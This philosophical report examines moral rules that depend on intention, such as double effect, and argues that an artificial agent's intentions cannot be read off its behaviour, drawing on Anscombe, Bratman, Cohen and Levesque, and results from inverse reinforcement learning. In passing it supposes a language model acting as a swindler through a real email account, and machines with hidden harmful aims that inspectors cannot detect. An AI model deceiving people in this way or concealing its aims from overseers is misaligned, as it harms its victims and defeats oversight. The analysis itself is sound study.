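# Moral rules that depend on intention, and why they are hard to write and check for artificial agents

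## Moral theories that judge intentions, and the problem they raise for machines

Several moral theories, which this report calls intention-sensitive, judge an act partly by what the agent was trying to do. Under such a theory, two acts can look the same from outside and have the same results, yet differ morally because the agents had different aims. People constantly apply rules of this kind to one another. Such rules are harder to apply to an artificial agent because an engineer has to write the rule down and somebody has to check that the machine follows it, when they can observe mostly the machine's behaviour.

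The standard example compares two bomber pilots who fly the same raid. Each drops an identical bomb on the same munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill the same number of civilians in the houses beside it. The first pilot wants those civilians dead because he expects their deaths to break the enemy's morale and shorten the war. The second wants to destroy the factory and would be glad to find the houses empty. Philosophers call the first a terror bomber and the second a tactical or strategic bomber. They usually give the two pilots different targets, but here the target is the same so that their outward actions are identical.

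### The doctrine of double effect

Many people judge that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly. The principle that is supposed to explain this judgement is the doctrine of double effect. Its origin usually goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends to save his own life, does not intend the death, and uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic writers turned the thought into a list of conditions. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, gives the classical version, on which an agent may act when all four of these hold:

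1. The act itself is good, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and merely foresees the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not a means to the good effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify bringing about the bad one.

Markoč divides the tactical bomber's raid into an end (winning the war), a means (destroying the factory) and a side effect (the deaths of non-combatants). The pilot's plan does not depend on the deaths, so the raid meets every condition if bombing a military target in this war is not wrong in itself and the factory matters enough to outweigh the deaths.

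The terror bomber has the same good end, but he intends the civilians' deaths as his means of achieving it. He therefore fails the conditions on intention and on means, and the importance of winning cannot make up for that because all four conditions have to hold together. Even if he regrets the deaths, he still intends them. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the principle may prohibit a harm that the agent regrets and produces only for the sake of a good end, if the harm is part of how he reaches that end.

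The doctrine permits unintended harm only when there is a serious enough reason for it, though it is commonly misread as permitting such harm in general. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Even if he only foresees the death, nothing about kidney stones could justify it. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to keep the foreseen harm as small as he can, and Michael Walzer argued that this includes accepting some extra risk. A tactical bomber who stays high for his own safety, when he could fly lower and hit the factory more precisely, may therefore also violate the doctrine.

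The condition on means has two readings, which give different results for the shared raid. What Markoč calls the objective reading concerns whether the harm in fact serves as a means, whatever the agent had in mind. On this reading the two pilots get the same verdict, because the causal facts are the same for both. If civilian deaths break morale, they do so whoever dropped the bomb. The pilots get different verdicts only on the subjective reading, which concerns what the agent intends as a means. Markoč thinks the doctrine's defenders do best to combine the two readings.

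### Other theories on which the inner state counts

Double effect is the most developed example, but Kant's ethics also judges intentions. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes a merchant who never overcharges inexperienced customers and charges everyone, even a child, the same price because it is good for business. Kant grants that the customers are served honestly but denies that the act has moral worth. The philosopher Velleman contrasts this merchant with a second shopkeeper who would rather shortchange people and refrains only because it is forbidden. On Kant's view, the second man's act does have moral worth, even though both shopkeepers take in the same money.

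Both shopkeepers did what duty requires, so both acted permissibly, and their acts differ only in worth. Kant's example of the lying promise is closer to the case of the bombers, because the intention determines whether the act is permissible. A man in difficulties makes a promise that he intends to break. Kant holds that this is contrary to duty, because if everyone in difficulties did the same, nobody would believe promises and it would become impossible to make one. Someone who intends to keep the promise may say exactly the same words.

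Virtue ethics, which starts from good character rather than from rules or results, puts even more weight on a person's state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* says that a virtue involves a "complex mindset". Someone who deals fairly only because honesty pays, or because she is afraid of being caught, is not an honest person, even though she does what an honest person would do.

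Lying is the most familiar example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* quotes a dictionary definition, "to make a false statement with the intention to deceive". A clerk who gives a traveller the wrong departure time may be lying or may have misread the timetable, and the clerk's words are the same either way. The usual philosophical definition requires that the speaker believe the statement false and intend to deceive, but *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers have recently argued that the intent is not necessary. Even on their view, lying depends on what the speaker believes, which an observer cannot see any more than an intention.

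### Intention, foresight, motive and "intentionality"

Here, an intention is what an agent aims at in acting, either as an end or as a means to an end. The report later discusses theories of what kind of mental state an intention is. Some related ideas are easy to confuse with intention.

Foresight is the expectation that something will result. Markoč's example is a runner who knows that she will get tired. She intends to run, but not to get tired. Older writers, including Bentham, called this kind of foresight "oblique intention", which has caused much confusion. Ordinary speech adds to the confusion, because doing something "intentionally" can mean aiming at it or merely doing it knowingly.

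A motive is what moves the agent. Markoč shows that the same intention can come from opposite motives, using two doctors who each give a lethal drug to a dying patient who has asked for it, one out of concern for the patient's dignity and the other out of hatred. A motive can also be something the agent cannot intend, as when fine weather is a runner's main motive for going out. In these terms the shopkeepers differ mostly in motive, since both intend to charge the fair price but only one does so to attract customers. Kant places moral worth in the principle on which a person acts, not in the aim. Somebody watching the shop would have much the same trouble telling the shopkeepers apart by motive or principle as by intention.

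In philosophy, "intentionality" is a technical term for the way a thought or sentence can be about something. The belief that a factory lies north of the river has intentionality because it is about the factory, though it involves no plan to do anything. A machine could have states that are about the world in this sense, but that would not show that it intends anything.

Whether an act is permissible is a separate question from how much blame the agent deserves for doing it. Everyone in the debate can agree that the terror bomber is a worse man than the tactical bomber. Under the doctrine of double effect, the terror bomber's act is also impermissible, which is a stronger claim.

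### The argument

The problem for artificial agents can now be set out in steps.

1. The theory's verdict on an act varies with the agent's intention.
2. Observable behaviour does not fix the intention.
3. A usable constraint on an artificial agent needs a test that a builder or checker can apply.
4. So nobody can specify the theory as a constraint on an artificial agent and verify from outside that the agent keeps to it.

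Denying (1) means holding that the verdict never depended on intention, as Markoč does for permissibility. Denying (2) means holding that behaviour is enough to establish what an agent intends, at least if we observe enough of it in enough different situations. Denying (3) means holding that a constraint can be worth having even if no outsider can test for it, as with a private resolution never to make false promises.

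Kant would have accepted (2) in a strong form. He wrote that moral worth depends on inner principles "which one does not see", and he thought that even the most searching self-examination could not rule out a hidden selfish impulse. Yet courts judge intentions every day. Legal systems generally make a malicious intention part of what a crime is, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) point out in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*.

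The argument depends on what "fix" means. If behaviour fixes an intention only when it leaves no possible doubt, then (2) is very hard to deny, but (3) would have to demand a test that leaves no doubt, and no court has one. If instead behaviour fixes an intention when it supports a confident judgement, then (3) seems reasonable, but (2) becomes a factual claim that may be true of some agents and false of others. A juror who infers a defendant's intention relies on a lifetime of experience with people, and how much of that experience applies to machines is an open question. The argument works only if "fix" means the same thing in (2) and (3), and it is easy to slide from the strict sense to the loose one without noticing.

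### The same gap in a simple machine

Three technical terms help explain what (2) means for an artificial agent. One example of such an agent is a controller that operates a reservoir's sluice gate. When the water rises above a certain mark, a town is in danger unless the gate opens, but opening it floods a farmer's field.

The controller's policy is the rule that maps situations to actions. Here, it opens the gate when the water is above the mark and otherwise keeps it shut. Its utility function assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose it adds 10 if the town stays safe, and subtracts 2 if the field floods and 1 for wear whenever the gate opens. A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. In this example, the town is safe unless the water is high and the gate is shut, and the field floods if the water is high, the gate is open and no bank protects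 the field. With high water and no bank, opening the gate scores 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 and keeping it shut scores 0, so a controller that maximises its score opens the gate.

Suppose someone with a grudge against the farmer builds a second controller. It assigns 3 points to a flooded field, minus 1 to opening the gate, and 0 to whatever happens to the town.

| Situation | First controller: open / shut | Second controller: open / shut |
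|---|---|---|
| High water, no bank | 7 / 0, opens | 2 / 0, opens |
| Low water, no bank | 9 / 10, stays shut | −1 / 0, stays shut |
| High water, bank round the field | 9 / 0, opens | −1 / 0, stays shut |

As long as the field has no bank, the two policies are identical. An inspector could read years of gate records and be unable to tell a machine that protects the town from one that ruins the farmer. If we change one variable in the causal model by adding the bank, the policies differ, because the second controller then leaves the town to flood.

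The inspector could not always tell a terror bomber from a tactical bomber by their scores alone. A terror bomber who hates killing would also give civilian deaths a negative score, but would still use them to win. The inspector would also need to know which causal route the bomber's plan relies on. In the formal version of double effect that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose, a utility function sorts effects into good (positive) and bad (negative), and separate conditions cover what the agent intends and whether the bad effects bring about the good ones.

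### Stating the rule and checking it

The usable test demanded in (3) requires both specification (stating exactly what the rule says) and verification (checking whether the agent follows it), and either can fail on its own.

The doctrine of double effect is hard to specify, even apart from the problem of inspecting a machine's intentions. Markoč shows that the classical conditions can serve only to permit acts that meet them, or also to forbid acts that break any of them. He takes the tradition to have meant them to do both. The doctrine may also ban intended harm absolutely, or only make it harder to justify than foreseen harm. Markoč objects that the milder version doesn't specify how much harder, and a programmer would have to choose a number even if a philosopher could leave the question open.

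Other rules are easy to state but hard to check. "Never make a promise that you intend to break" is clear, but the person who hears a promise cannot tell at that moment whether the speaker is following the rule. Some standards are instead easier to check than to define, as when a driving examiner can often recognise considerate driving without being able to say what it is.

An engineer can use Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's framework to build a system that complies with double effect from the start, or add it to an existing system as a layer that checks compliance. They say the checking layer could work with any architecture, including neural networks, provided that the system exposes a few parameters of its model. The checker therefore needs more than observable behaviour, so an inspector who had only the gate records could not use it.

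## What an intention is

The inspector in the reservoir example could not find either controller's aim in the gate records. Whether she could find it with better access depends on what an intention is, and rival accounts imply that she should look in different places.

Part of the difficulty is that the word "intention" covers several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists an intention for the future (a pilot means to fly tomorrow), the intention with which someone acts (he flies in order to destroy a factory) and acting intentionally (he presses the release button on purpose). Most philosophers of action now explain all three by a mental state of intending. A minority, following the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, start from the action.

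### Intention as a private act of the mind

In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) criticized the view that an intention is an inner event, something an agent does in his mind just before he acts. On this view, nobody else could observe an intention, so an outsider would have only the agent's word for it. She attributed the view to the "Cartesian psychology" that she thought had dominated philosophy since the seventeenth century. She argued that it wrecks any moral rule that depends on intention, because an agent who can produce the inner act at will can make any deed lawful with "a little speech" to himself about what he means to be doing.

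People have reasoned this way. Anscombe mentions a seventeenth-century doctrine that a servant may hold the ladder for his criminal master so long as he is only trying to keep his job. Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, quotes Pascal mocking a similar ruling, which allowed a gentleman to go to the place set for a duel if he meant only to walk there and defend himself if attacked. Anscombe's modern example is the devout bomber who destroys a city and tells himself that the deaths are accidental.

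Anscombe accepted the distinction between intended and foreseen results. A man who goes to prison rather than do something wrong doesn't intend to lose his job, though he knows he will. But she denied that an agent can choose, by an inner act, whether a result is intended or only foreseen. If a commander has chosen civilians' deaths as his means of winning a war, he intends them, whatever he tells himself.

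Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies. In a passage quoted in O'Brien's *Actions and questions*, she specifies that this is the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. "Because I was startled" explains how a cup fell off the table, but it gives no such reason. An agent who says "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question, but one who says "For no particular reason" does not, so idle actions can be intentional too.

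Asking "Why?" repeatedly about an action shows how different descriptions of it are connected. In Anscombe's best-known example, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* presents it, a man moves his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water in order to refill a house's supply. In the original, the water is poisoned, and he may be refilling the supply in order to kill the people inside. Anscombe held that the intention consists in how these descriptions connect as answers to "Why?", and that when we call his action intentional we are not mentioning an extra feature that accompanies it.

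The answers also commit him to responding to news about his goal. According to Anscombe, a man cannot be doing one thing in order to bring about another if he ignores the news that the second thing won't happen. Suppose somebody tells both pilots, before they reach the factory, that the houses beside it are empty. The tactical bomber can carry on as before. The terror bomber can disbelieve the report, turn back or find some new reason to drop the bomb, but he can no longer drop it in order to kill those civilians. His intention therefore has consequences that other people could observe, even if none of them occur in the actual raid.

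Anscombe had a public dispute in mind as well as a philosophical one. In *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, Wiseman connects the book with her 1956 protest against Oxford's award of an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One of Truman's defenders argued that signing an order does not by itself make a man responsible. Anscombe thought an enquiry into intention should look first at "what a man actually does", and in her view what Truman did was order a massacre.

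Chappell builds on this to claim that intentions are normally public. When a man crosses the street towards a bar, licking his lips and feeling for his wallet, we see that he wants a beer much as we see the time on a clock. We may even know his intention better than he does. If he tells himself every evening that he is only stopping by to ask about a friend, but has stayed until closing time every evening for 25 years, his inner speech does little to show what he intends.

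The obvious objection is that people conceal their aims. The man might be an actor or an undercover detective. Chappell replies that forged banknotes don't show that there are no real ones, and that we can be mistaken about an intention only because we usually get intentions right. That seems true, and it rules out everyone concealing everything. But it doesn't help an inspector who needs to know how often the agents she is inspecting fake their intentions, because showing that genuine intentions exist doesn't establish how common fake ones are.

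Chappell also discusses two men, John and George, who make the same movements as they run towards a woman from opposite sides, one to attack her and the other to pull her to safety. Chappell concedes that in some such cases nobody could ever establish what a dead man had intended, but points out that a court would look at his history, such as whether he was violent or obsessed with her. On this account, an outsider's evidence of what someone intended comes from that person's whole life, and very little of it comes from a few seconds of movement.

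Chappell also notes that an action usually has several intentions. On one bicycle ride he meant to get some exercise, test a new bike and beat his best time. An inspector who finds one harmless aim behind a machine's action has therefore not ruled out a harmful one. Chappell also thinks that shared human conventions determine what counts as intending something, and are not just evidence of it. We have few settled conventions for interpreting machines, so if he is right, a machine's intention may sometimes be indeterminate, and a better instrument would not help in those cases.

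### Intention as part of a plan

An account that starts from action does not easily explain the intentions of people who have not yet acted. Someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book. Anscombe's followers answer that the reviewer is already, in a minimal way, in the course of writing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. It is hard to explain how his steps are still directed at following that route without mentioning an intention that exists apart from them.

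The American philosopher Michael Bratman made these forward-looking intentions central to his account of intention. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) observes that we apply the idea of intention to both actions and states of mind. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. For example, a pilot decides on Monday to attack a factory on Friday, but leaves the altitude and time to be decided later. His decision differs from a strong wish because he treats the matter as settled and reasons from it.

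Bratman identifies an intention by its role in the agent's thinking. An agent who intends something works out how to bring it about, rules out options that conflict with it, and tracks his progress, trying again if he fails. The two bombers differ in all three respects, even though they have the same target.

| What an intention does | Terror bomber | Tactical bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a problem about means | He must work out how to kill the civilians, for example at what hour the houses are full. | He must work out how to destroy the factory. How to kill the civilians is not a problem he has to solve. |
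| Rules out conflicting options | A feint attack would make the flight safer but would send the families to their shelters, so he has to reject it. | He can adopt the feint, and has an extra reason to like it. |
| Keeps effort on track | If the families leave, he waits for them to return. If they survive, he comes back. | If the families leave, he flies on. If the factory survives, he comes back. |

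An inspector could in principle find an intention of this kind in planning notes, rejected options and reactions to setbacks, but she would have to read them carefully. A terror bomber might ask when the houses are full so that he can strike then. A tactical bomber who takes seriously his duty to limit the harm will ask the same question so that he can strike at another time. She could tell the two pilots apart only by what they did with the answer.

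The table also fills in details that the usual story leaves out. Di Nucci argues in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* that the standard thought experiment leaves the two pilots' psychologies underdetermined. On Bratman's account, the missing details are how each pilot would reason and react if circumstances changed. If the pilots would respond identically to every item in the table, then on this account their intentions would not differ.

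### Intention as choice with commitment

Bratman described these roles in ordinary prose, which a programmer cannot run. Two computer scientists, Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, turned them into a logic for artificial agents. They built intention out of belief and choice, with the idea of a persistent goal in between. Put informally, an agent has a persistent goal that *p* when:

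1. it has chosen that *p* should be true at some later time;
2. it believes that *p* is not true yet;
3. it will keep this goal at least until it believes that *p* has come true or that *p* never can.

A looser version also lets the agent give up the goal when it is no longer relevant, as when a pilot abandons a raid because the war has ended. An intention is then a persistent goal that the agent itself will act.

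Double effect needs such a logic to keep side effects out of what the agent intends, so Intend(*p*) and Believe(*p* → *q*) must not together imply Intend(*q*). *Intention is choice with commitment* claims this in its abstract as one of the formalism's results. In the formalism, the agent chooses among the futures it believes possible. If the tactical bomber is sure that destroying the factory will kill the civilians, they die in every future he has chosen, so in the thin sense of "chosen" he has chosen their deaths as well.

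But their deaths are not a persistent goal of his. If he learns that the houses are empty, he stops expecting the deaths and drops them from his chosen futures, although the civilians are still alive and he could find another way to kill them. The third clause forbids dropping a persistent goal like this, without achieving it or finding it impossible. The terror bomber would keep the goal in the same situation. On this definition, an aim differs from a side effect in the conditions under which the agent would drop it.

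The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Chappell quotes, proposed counting every consequence that an agent foresees as certain or probable as part of what he intends. An outsider could apply this rule more easily, since she would need to know only what the agent expected. Chappell replies that his bicycle ride was certain to alter the local health service's exercise statistics very slightly, and that it is absurd to say he intended this.

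Roughley takes a middle position in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*. On this view, an agent who knowingly causes a side effect does more than foresee it, because he opts for a "total package" and accepts the part he doesn't want. Roughley's example is Gill, who drinks gin to get drunk and knows that she is risking a hangover. It doesn't help her to say that she would not opt for a hangover in other circumstances, since in other circumstances she would not opt to get drunk either. This is a fair objection to loose appeals to what somebody "would have wanted". Cohen and Levesque's test is narrower, because it concerns what Gill would do if she still wanted to be drunk but drinking would not give her a hangover.

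Of these accounts, this one gives an inspector the most definite place to look, provided the machine was built to suit it. An engineer can write an agent that stores its current intentions in a list, which the inspector can print. But the label on an entry is weak evidence of an intention. If the program kept an entry called "protect the town" but never used it to choose or abandon an action, the entry would be a little speech in Anscombe's sense.

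### Intention as a pattern that predicts behaviour

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett approaches intention from the observer's side. He distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can use its physics, use its design, or treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires. He calls the third the intentional stance ("intentional" here means being about something, so it covers beliefs as well as aims). This is the only practical way to predict a strong chess program's moves. Nobody can trace the circuits during a game, but anyone who knows chess can see that the program will move its queen out of danger.

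Dennett holds that a system whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact to discover. On this view, the outsider's problem largely disappears, because the system's aim lies in a pattern of behaviour that she can observe.

Critics object that this attributes far too much, since it implies that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is too cold. Dennett accepted this way of speaking about thermostats, but as a limiting case, because a simple description of the device predicts everything it does and talk of its wishes adds nothing. Intention then becomes a matter of degree, with no sharp line where it begins. That may be acceptable in psychology, but it is awkward for a moral rule that forbids an act if it is done with a certain intention.

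To apply double effect, an inspector also has to know which result an agent is pursuing. The stance does not determine this when two aims predict the same behaviour, as the two reservoir controllers' aims do while the field has no bank.

### Whether a learned system without plans can intend anything

Unlike Bratman's planner and Cohen and Levesque's agent, many learned systems do not look ahead. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually adjusts its policy to collect more reward. A model-based agent uses a representation of its surroundings to predict the results of its actions. A model-free agent has no such representation, and after training it takes the action its policy gives for the current situation.

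Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that even a model-free agent can have intentions. They compare it with what some psychologists call System 1, fast and habitual thinking, as opposed to slow deliberation (System 2). They warn that psychologists dispute this division. People do many things intentionally out of habit, such as braking at a red light without deliberating.

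Ashton and Franklin then turn to a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which someone acts intending to bring about a result if he wants it, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning. Rewarding an agent for the result might count as making the agent want it. Training makes an action more likely if it has tended to produce the result, and that might count as acting on a belief. Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch "belief" too far, since the agent has no representation of what its action will lead to.

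Ashton and Franklin also consider Duff's test of failure, on which an agent intends an effect if it would consider the action a failure without that effect. Some model-free agents learn a value function, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Getting less reward than estimated is a little like disappointment. Ashton and Franklin conclude that we can call a model-free agent intentional only if we consider it together with the environment that trained it.

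The comparison with habit is weaker than it looks. It relies on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that a habitual action is intentional only if the agent consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. The driver meets this condition, having once decided to obey traffic lights, but the model-free agent never decided anything, so its "habits" don't come from an earlier intention.

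Tying intention to the training environment also has an odd result. Suppose two engineers train model-free controllers for the reservoir in a valley where no field has a bank, with sensors that register only the water level. One engineer rewards the controller when the town stays safe, and the other rewards it when the field floods. Both controllers learn to open the gate when the water is above the mark and keep it shut when the water is below. If training determines intention, the second controller intends the flood and the first does not. Yet the two would behave identically, even if someone later built a bank, and an inspector could not tell them apart by examining the machines, because the difference exists only in the training records. Bratman's account seems to give a better verdict for machines this simple. It implies that neither controller intends the flood, since neither would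 act differently if the field stayed dry.

Ashton and Franklin are more convincing on why the question can't be avoided. Competition law, for instance, often prohibits conduct intended to drive other companies out of business, and nobody can enforce such a law against an algorithm without some way of saying what the algorithm intends. They also point out that the agent cannot explain its actions and that an instruction such as "do not lie" is hard to convey to it.

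### Language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and developers usually train it further by rewarding good answers or completed tasks. Unlike the reservoir controllers, a language model working on a long programming task may write out a plan, look for a way to carry out each step, reject a shortcut that would break an earlier step, and try again when a test fails. These are the roles by which Bratman identifies an intention. If intentions are defined by their roles, the fact that nobody programmed the network to have plans is no reason to deny that it has intentions. The model will also answer the question "Why are you doing that?", often sensibly.

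A model's stated reasons are weak evidence of its intentions. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can give a plausible reason for almost any action, whether or not that reason led to the action. People also make up reasons, as Chappell's drinker does, but we can then rely on shared conventions, which may not apply to a machine.

A second doubt comes from the difference between intending and predicting. Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his own list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if they don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. A system that learned by predicting text might produce a "plan" in the detective's way, as a guess about what will come next. When its work and its plan differ, a system that corrects the work is using the plan as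 the shopper does, while one that rewrites the plan to fit the work is closer to the detective.

The most serious objection is that a language model can play almost any role, such as a loyal assistant or a swindler, depending on its instructions. Perhaps it only produces what a character with certain intentions would say, just as an actor who plays a murderer does not intend to kill anybody. Cohen and Levesque's definition gives this objection some force, because it requires a goal to persist, and a goal that disappears when a user rewords a request has hardly done so. But the comparison with an actor holds only while the model's actions have no real effects. If a model playing a swindler has access to a real email account, it sends real emails, and it may revise them when the victim hesitates. The aim then guides the model's conduct and survives setbacks, and it makes little difference to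 the victim, or to Bratman's account, that it began as a role.

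## Why behaviour alone does not settle what an agent intends

The case against intention-sensitive rules for machines depends on the premise that an observer cannot tell what an agent intends from its behaviour alone. This must be true even if the observer has watched the agent carefully for a long time.

### Two cars and a dog

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use two self-driving systems, d1 and d2, to argue that behaviour alone does not settle what an agent intends. Each has to hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. But d2 has learned to like killing dogs, and intends to do so whenever its normal driving allows. The systems have the same utility function and available actions. Under Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version of double effect, d1 complies and d2 does not, because d2 intends the dog's death. They conclude that a checker needs access to a system's intentions at all times,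 and that a complete black box is "impossible to verify".

The two systems can share a utility function if it measures moral goodness, because a dog's death then counts as bad even if d2 likes killing dogs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord introduce it as a "utility or goodness function" for states of the world, and they use it to sort effects into good and bad. If the function instead recorded what each system wants, they could not share it, since a dead dog should score higher for d2 than for d1. The formal rule would also give an absurd verdict. It forbids intending an effect only if the effect has negative utility, so a dead dog could count as a good effect, and d2 would pass the test because it likes killing dogs.

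Govindarajulu and Bringsjord deny that we can always derive an agent's intentions from its utilities, which here reflect what the agent wants, not what is morally good. For example, winning a million dollars has high utility, but most rational people don't intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach. A list of an agent's wants therefore does not tell us what it intends. The list might be enough if we also knew how likely the agent thinks it is to succeed, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord agree that intentions depend on at least the agent's wants and this estimate.

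An agent can even want an outcome and expect it without intending it. A driver who wants his neighbour's dog dead may swerve purely to avoid hitting a child, knowing that he will kill the dog. The dog's death is then only a welcome side effect. This example supports Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's conclusion better than the million-dollar example does.

The example does not fully support the premise, because the two systems behave alike only in this emergency. On an empty road with a dog asleep on the verge, d2 would leave its lane and d1 would not. It seems that an observer who knew what each system would do in every situation could tell them apart.

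### A robot that always turns left

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour is not enough to infer its preferences. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. They treat behaviour as the result of a hidden reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a hidden planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. They assume the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so she would learn nothing from watching it for longer.

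Consider a robot that turns left at every junction. At least three combinations of planner and reward explain this:

| Explanation | Reward for left | Reward for right | How the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the turn with the higher reward |
| Minimiser | 0 | 1 | Takes the turn with the lower reward |
| Reflex | 0 | 0 | Turns left whatever the rewards are |

Three robots will turn left at every junction they reach, but they differ in what they want. The maximiser wants to turn left and does so. The minimiser wants to turn right but always does the opposite of what it wants, and the reflex robot turns left without wanting anything.

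Armstrong and Mindermann construct explanations like these for any policy, however complicated. They also prove, more generally, that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its reward and follow the policy anyway. The left-turning robot could therefore have a reward for reaching the sea, or for anything else. This also matters to anyone who wants to help the robot. Drawing on an earlier result, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a helper does, it might fall short of what the robot wants by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

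The theorem also applies to the two reservoir controllers. After a bank was built round the field, the controller with a grudge against the farmer let the town flood, which revealed its intention. But that inference relied on knowing that each controller maximises its score. Otherwise, that controller might have been trying to protect the town and planning badly.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

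The minimiser may seem a silly explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists do, doesn't solve the problem. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

An explanation of an agent's behaviour combines a planner with a reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function generates the agent's policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. The reflex explanation is that program plus a short statement that the reward is zero, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. So is the explanation in which the agent gets a reward for whatever it does. Simplicity doesn't rule out a perverse agent either. Putting a minus sign in front of both the true planner and the true reward function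 leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the signs cancel. The new explanation is barely longer than the true one, but in it the agent wants the opposite of what it really wants. All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could contrive one in which the true explanation is a single character.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of a human being would be much longer than the empty ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. It would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is the weakest part of their case, because a long explanation can still be the shortest one available. Perhaps the shortest program for a woman's behaviour computes what she wants and then how she goes about getting it. The empty explanations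 would then have to include that program, and would be slightly longer than the true one.

Two cancelling minus signs are a problem for inferring preferences, even though physicists don't worry that anyone could add them to a theory of gravity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, grants that two physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice, because either will do for predicting. But someone who wants to help the left-turning robot, or to judge it, has to know which way it wants to go. Even if the true explanation is the shortest, it is only a few characters shorter than its exact opposite, a very small difference on which to base a moral verdict.

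### What assuming rationality adds

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely or how rational the agent is. If we assume that the left-turning robot maximises its reward, we can rule out the minimiser, but we still can't tell whether the robot wants to turn left. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, a reward of zero for everything also explains the behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

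A common alternative is to assume noisy rationality, meaning that an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The agent usually takes the better option, and makes fewer mistakes when the difference in value is large. On this assumption, a robot that turns left 88 times in 100 values left about 2 units more than right, because e² / (e² + 1) is about 0.88. Its reward can't be zero for everything, since it would then turn left only half the time.

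But people's mistakes are often systematic, so on this assumption a learner who fails five driving tests by making the same error looks like someone who wants to fail. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) relies on a similar assumption when it takes an agent to intend a result if its policy is close to the best one for reaching it. It allows for agents that fall short because their training ended early or because they are balancing several goals, but it would still attribute to the minimiser the opposite of its actual intention.

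Even if an agent really is noisily rational, its behaviour doesn't reveal a unique reward once its actions have later consequences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the exact limit. Let s be the agent's present situation, s′ its next one, and β the discount it applies to later rewards. We can then take any bounded function Φ of the situation and add

Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

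to the reward without changing the agent's behaviour, where E is the expected value. In effect, the agent receives a payment for the situation it is in and gives back the payment for the one it enters next. Over time everything cancels except the payment for its starting point, which it can't change. Ignoring the discount, a robot that wants only to get home will behave exactly like one that also likes reaching a certain bridge and equally dislikes leaving it. Its route can't show whether it cares about the bridge for its own sake, and no amount of extra data helps.

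Other recent work tries to recover less than the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that an observer who has seen an agent in sufficiently different environments can apply what she has learned to new ones, even if she hasn't fully identified the reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that produces roughly the same strategic behaviour in a game as the true reward. Even this can fail when the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies.

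Predicting what an agent will do is enough for many engineering purposes, but whether it is enough for double effect depends on what an intention is. If Dennett is right that an aim is nothing more than a pattern that predicts behaviour, there is no hidden fact about which of the three explanations of the left-turning robot is true. But if an intention is a state that helps to produce the behaviour, one of the explanations is true, and we can never tell which by watching the robot.

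### What the agent believes

Even a perfectly rational agent's aims can be hard to infer from its actions if we don't know its beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat, but he is betting as if he had them. She calls. She may want the money and believe, given the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, given his confidence, that he has the better hand. Calling is rational in either case, though the two aims are opposites.

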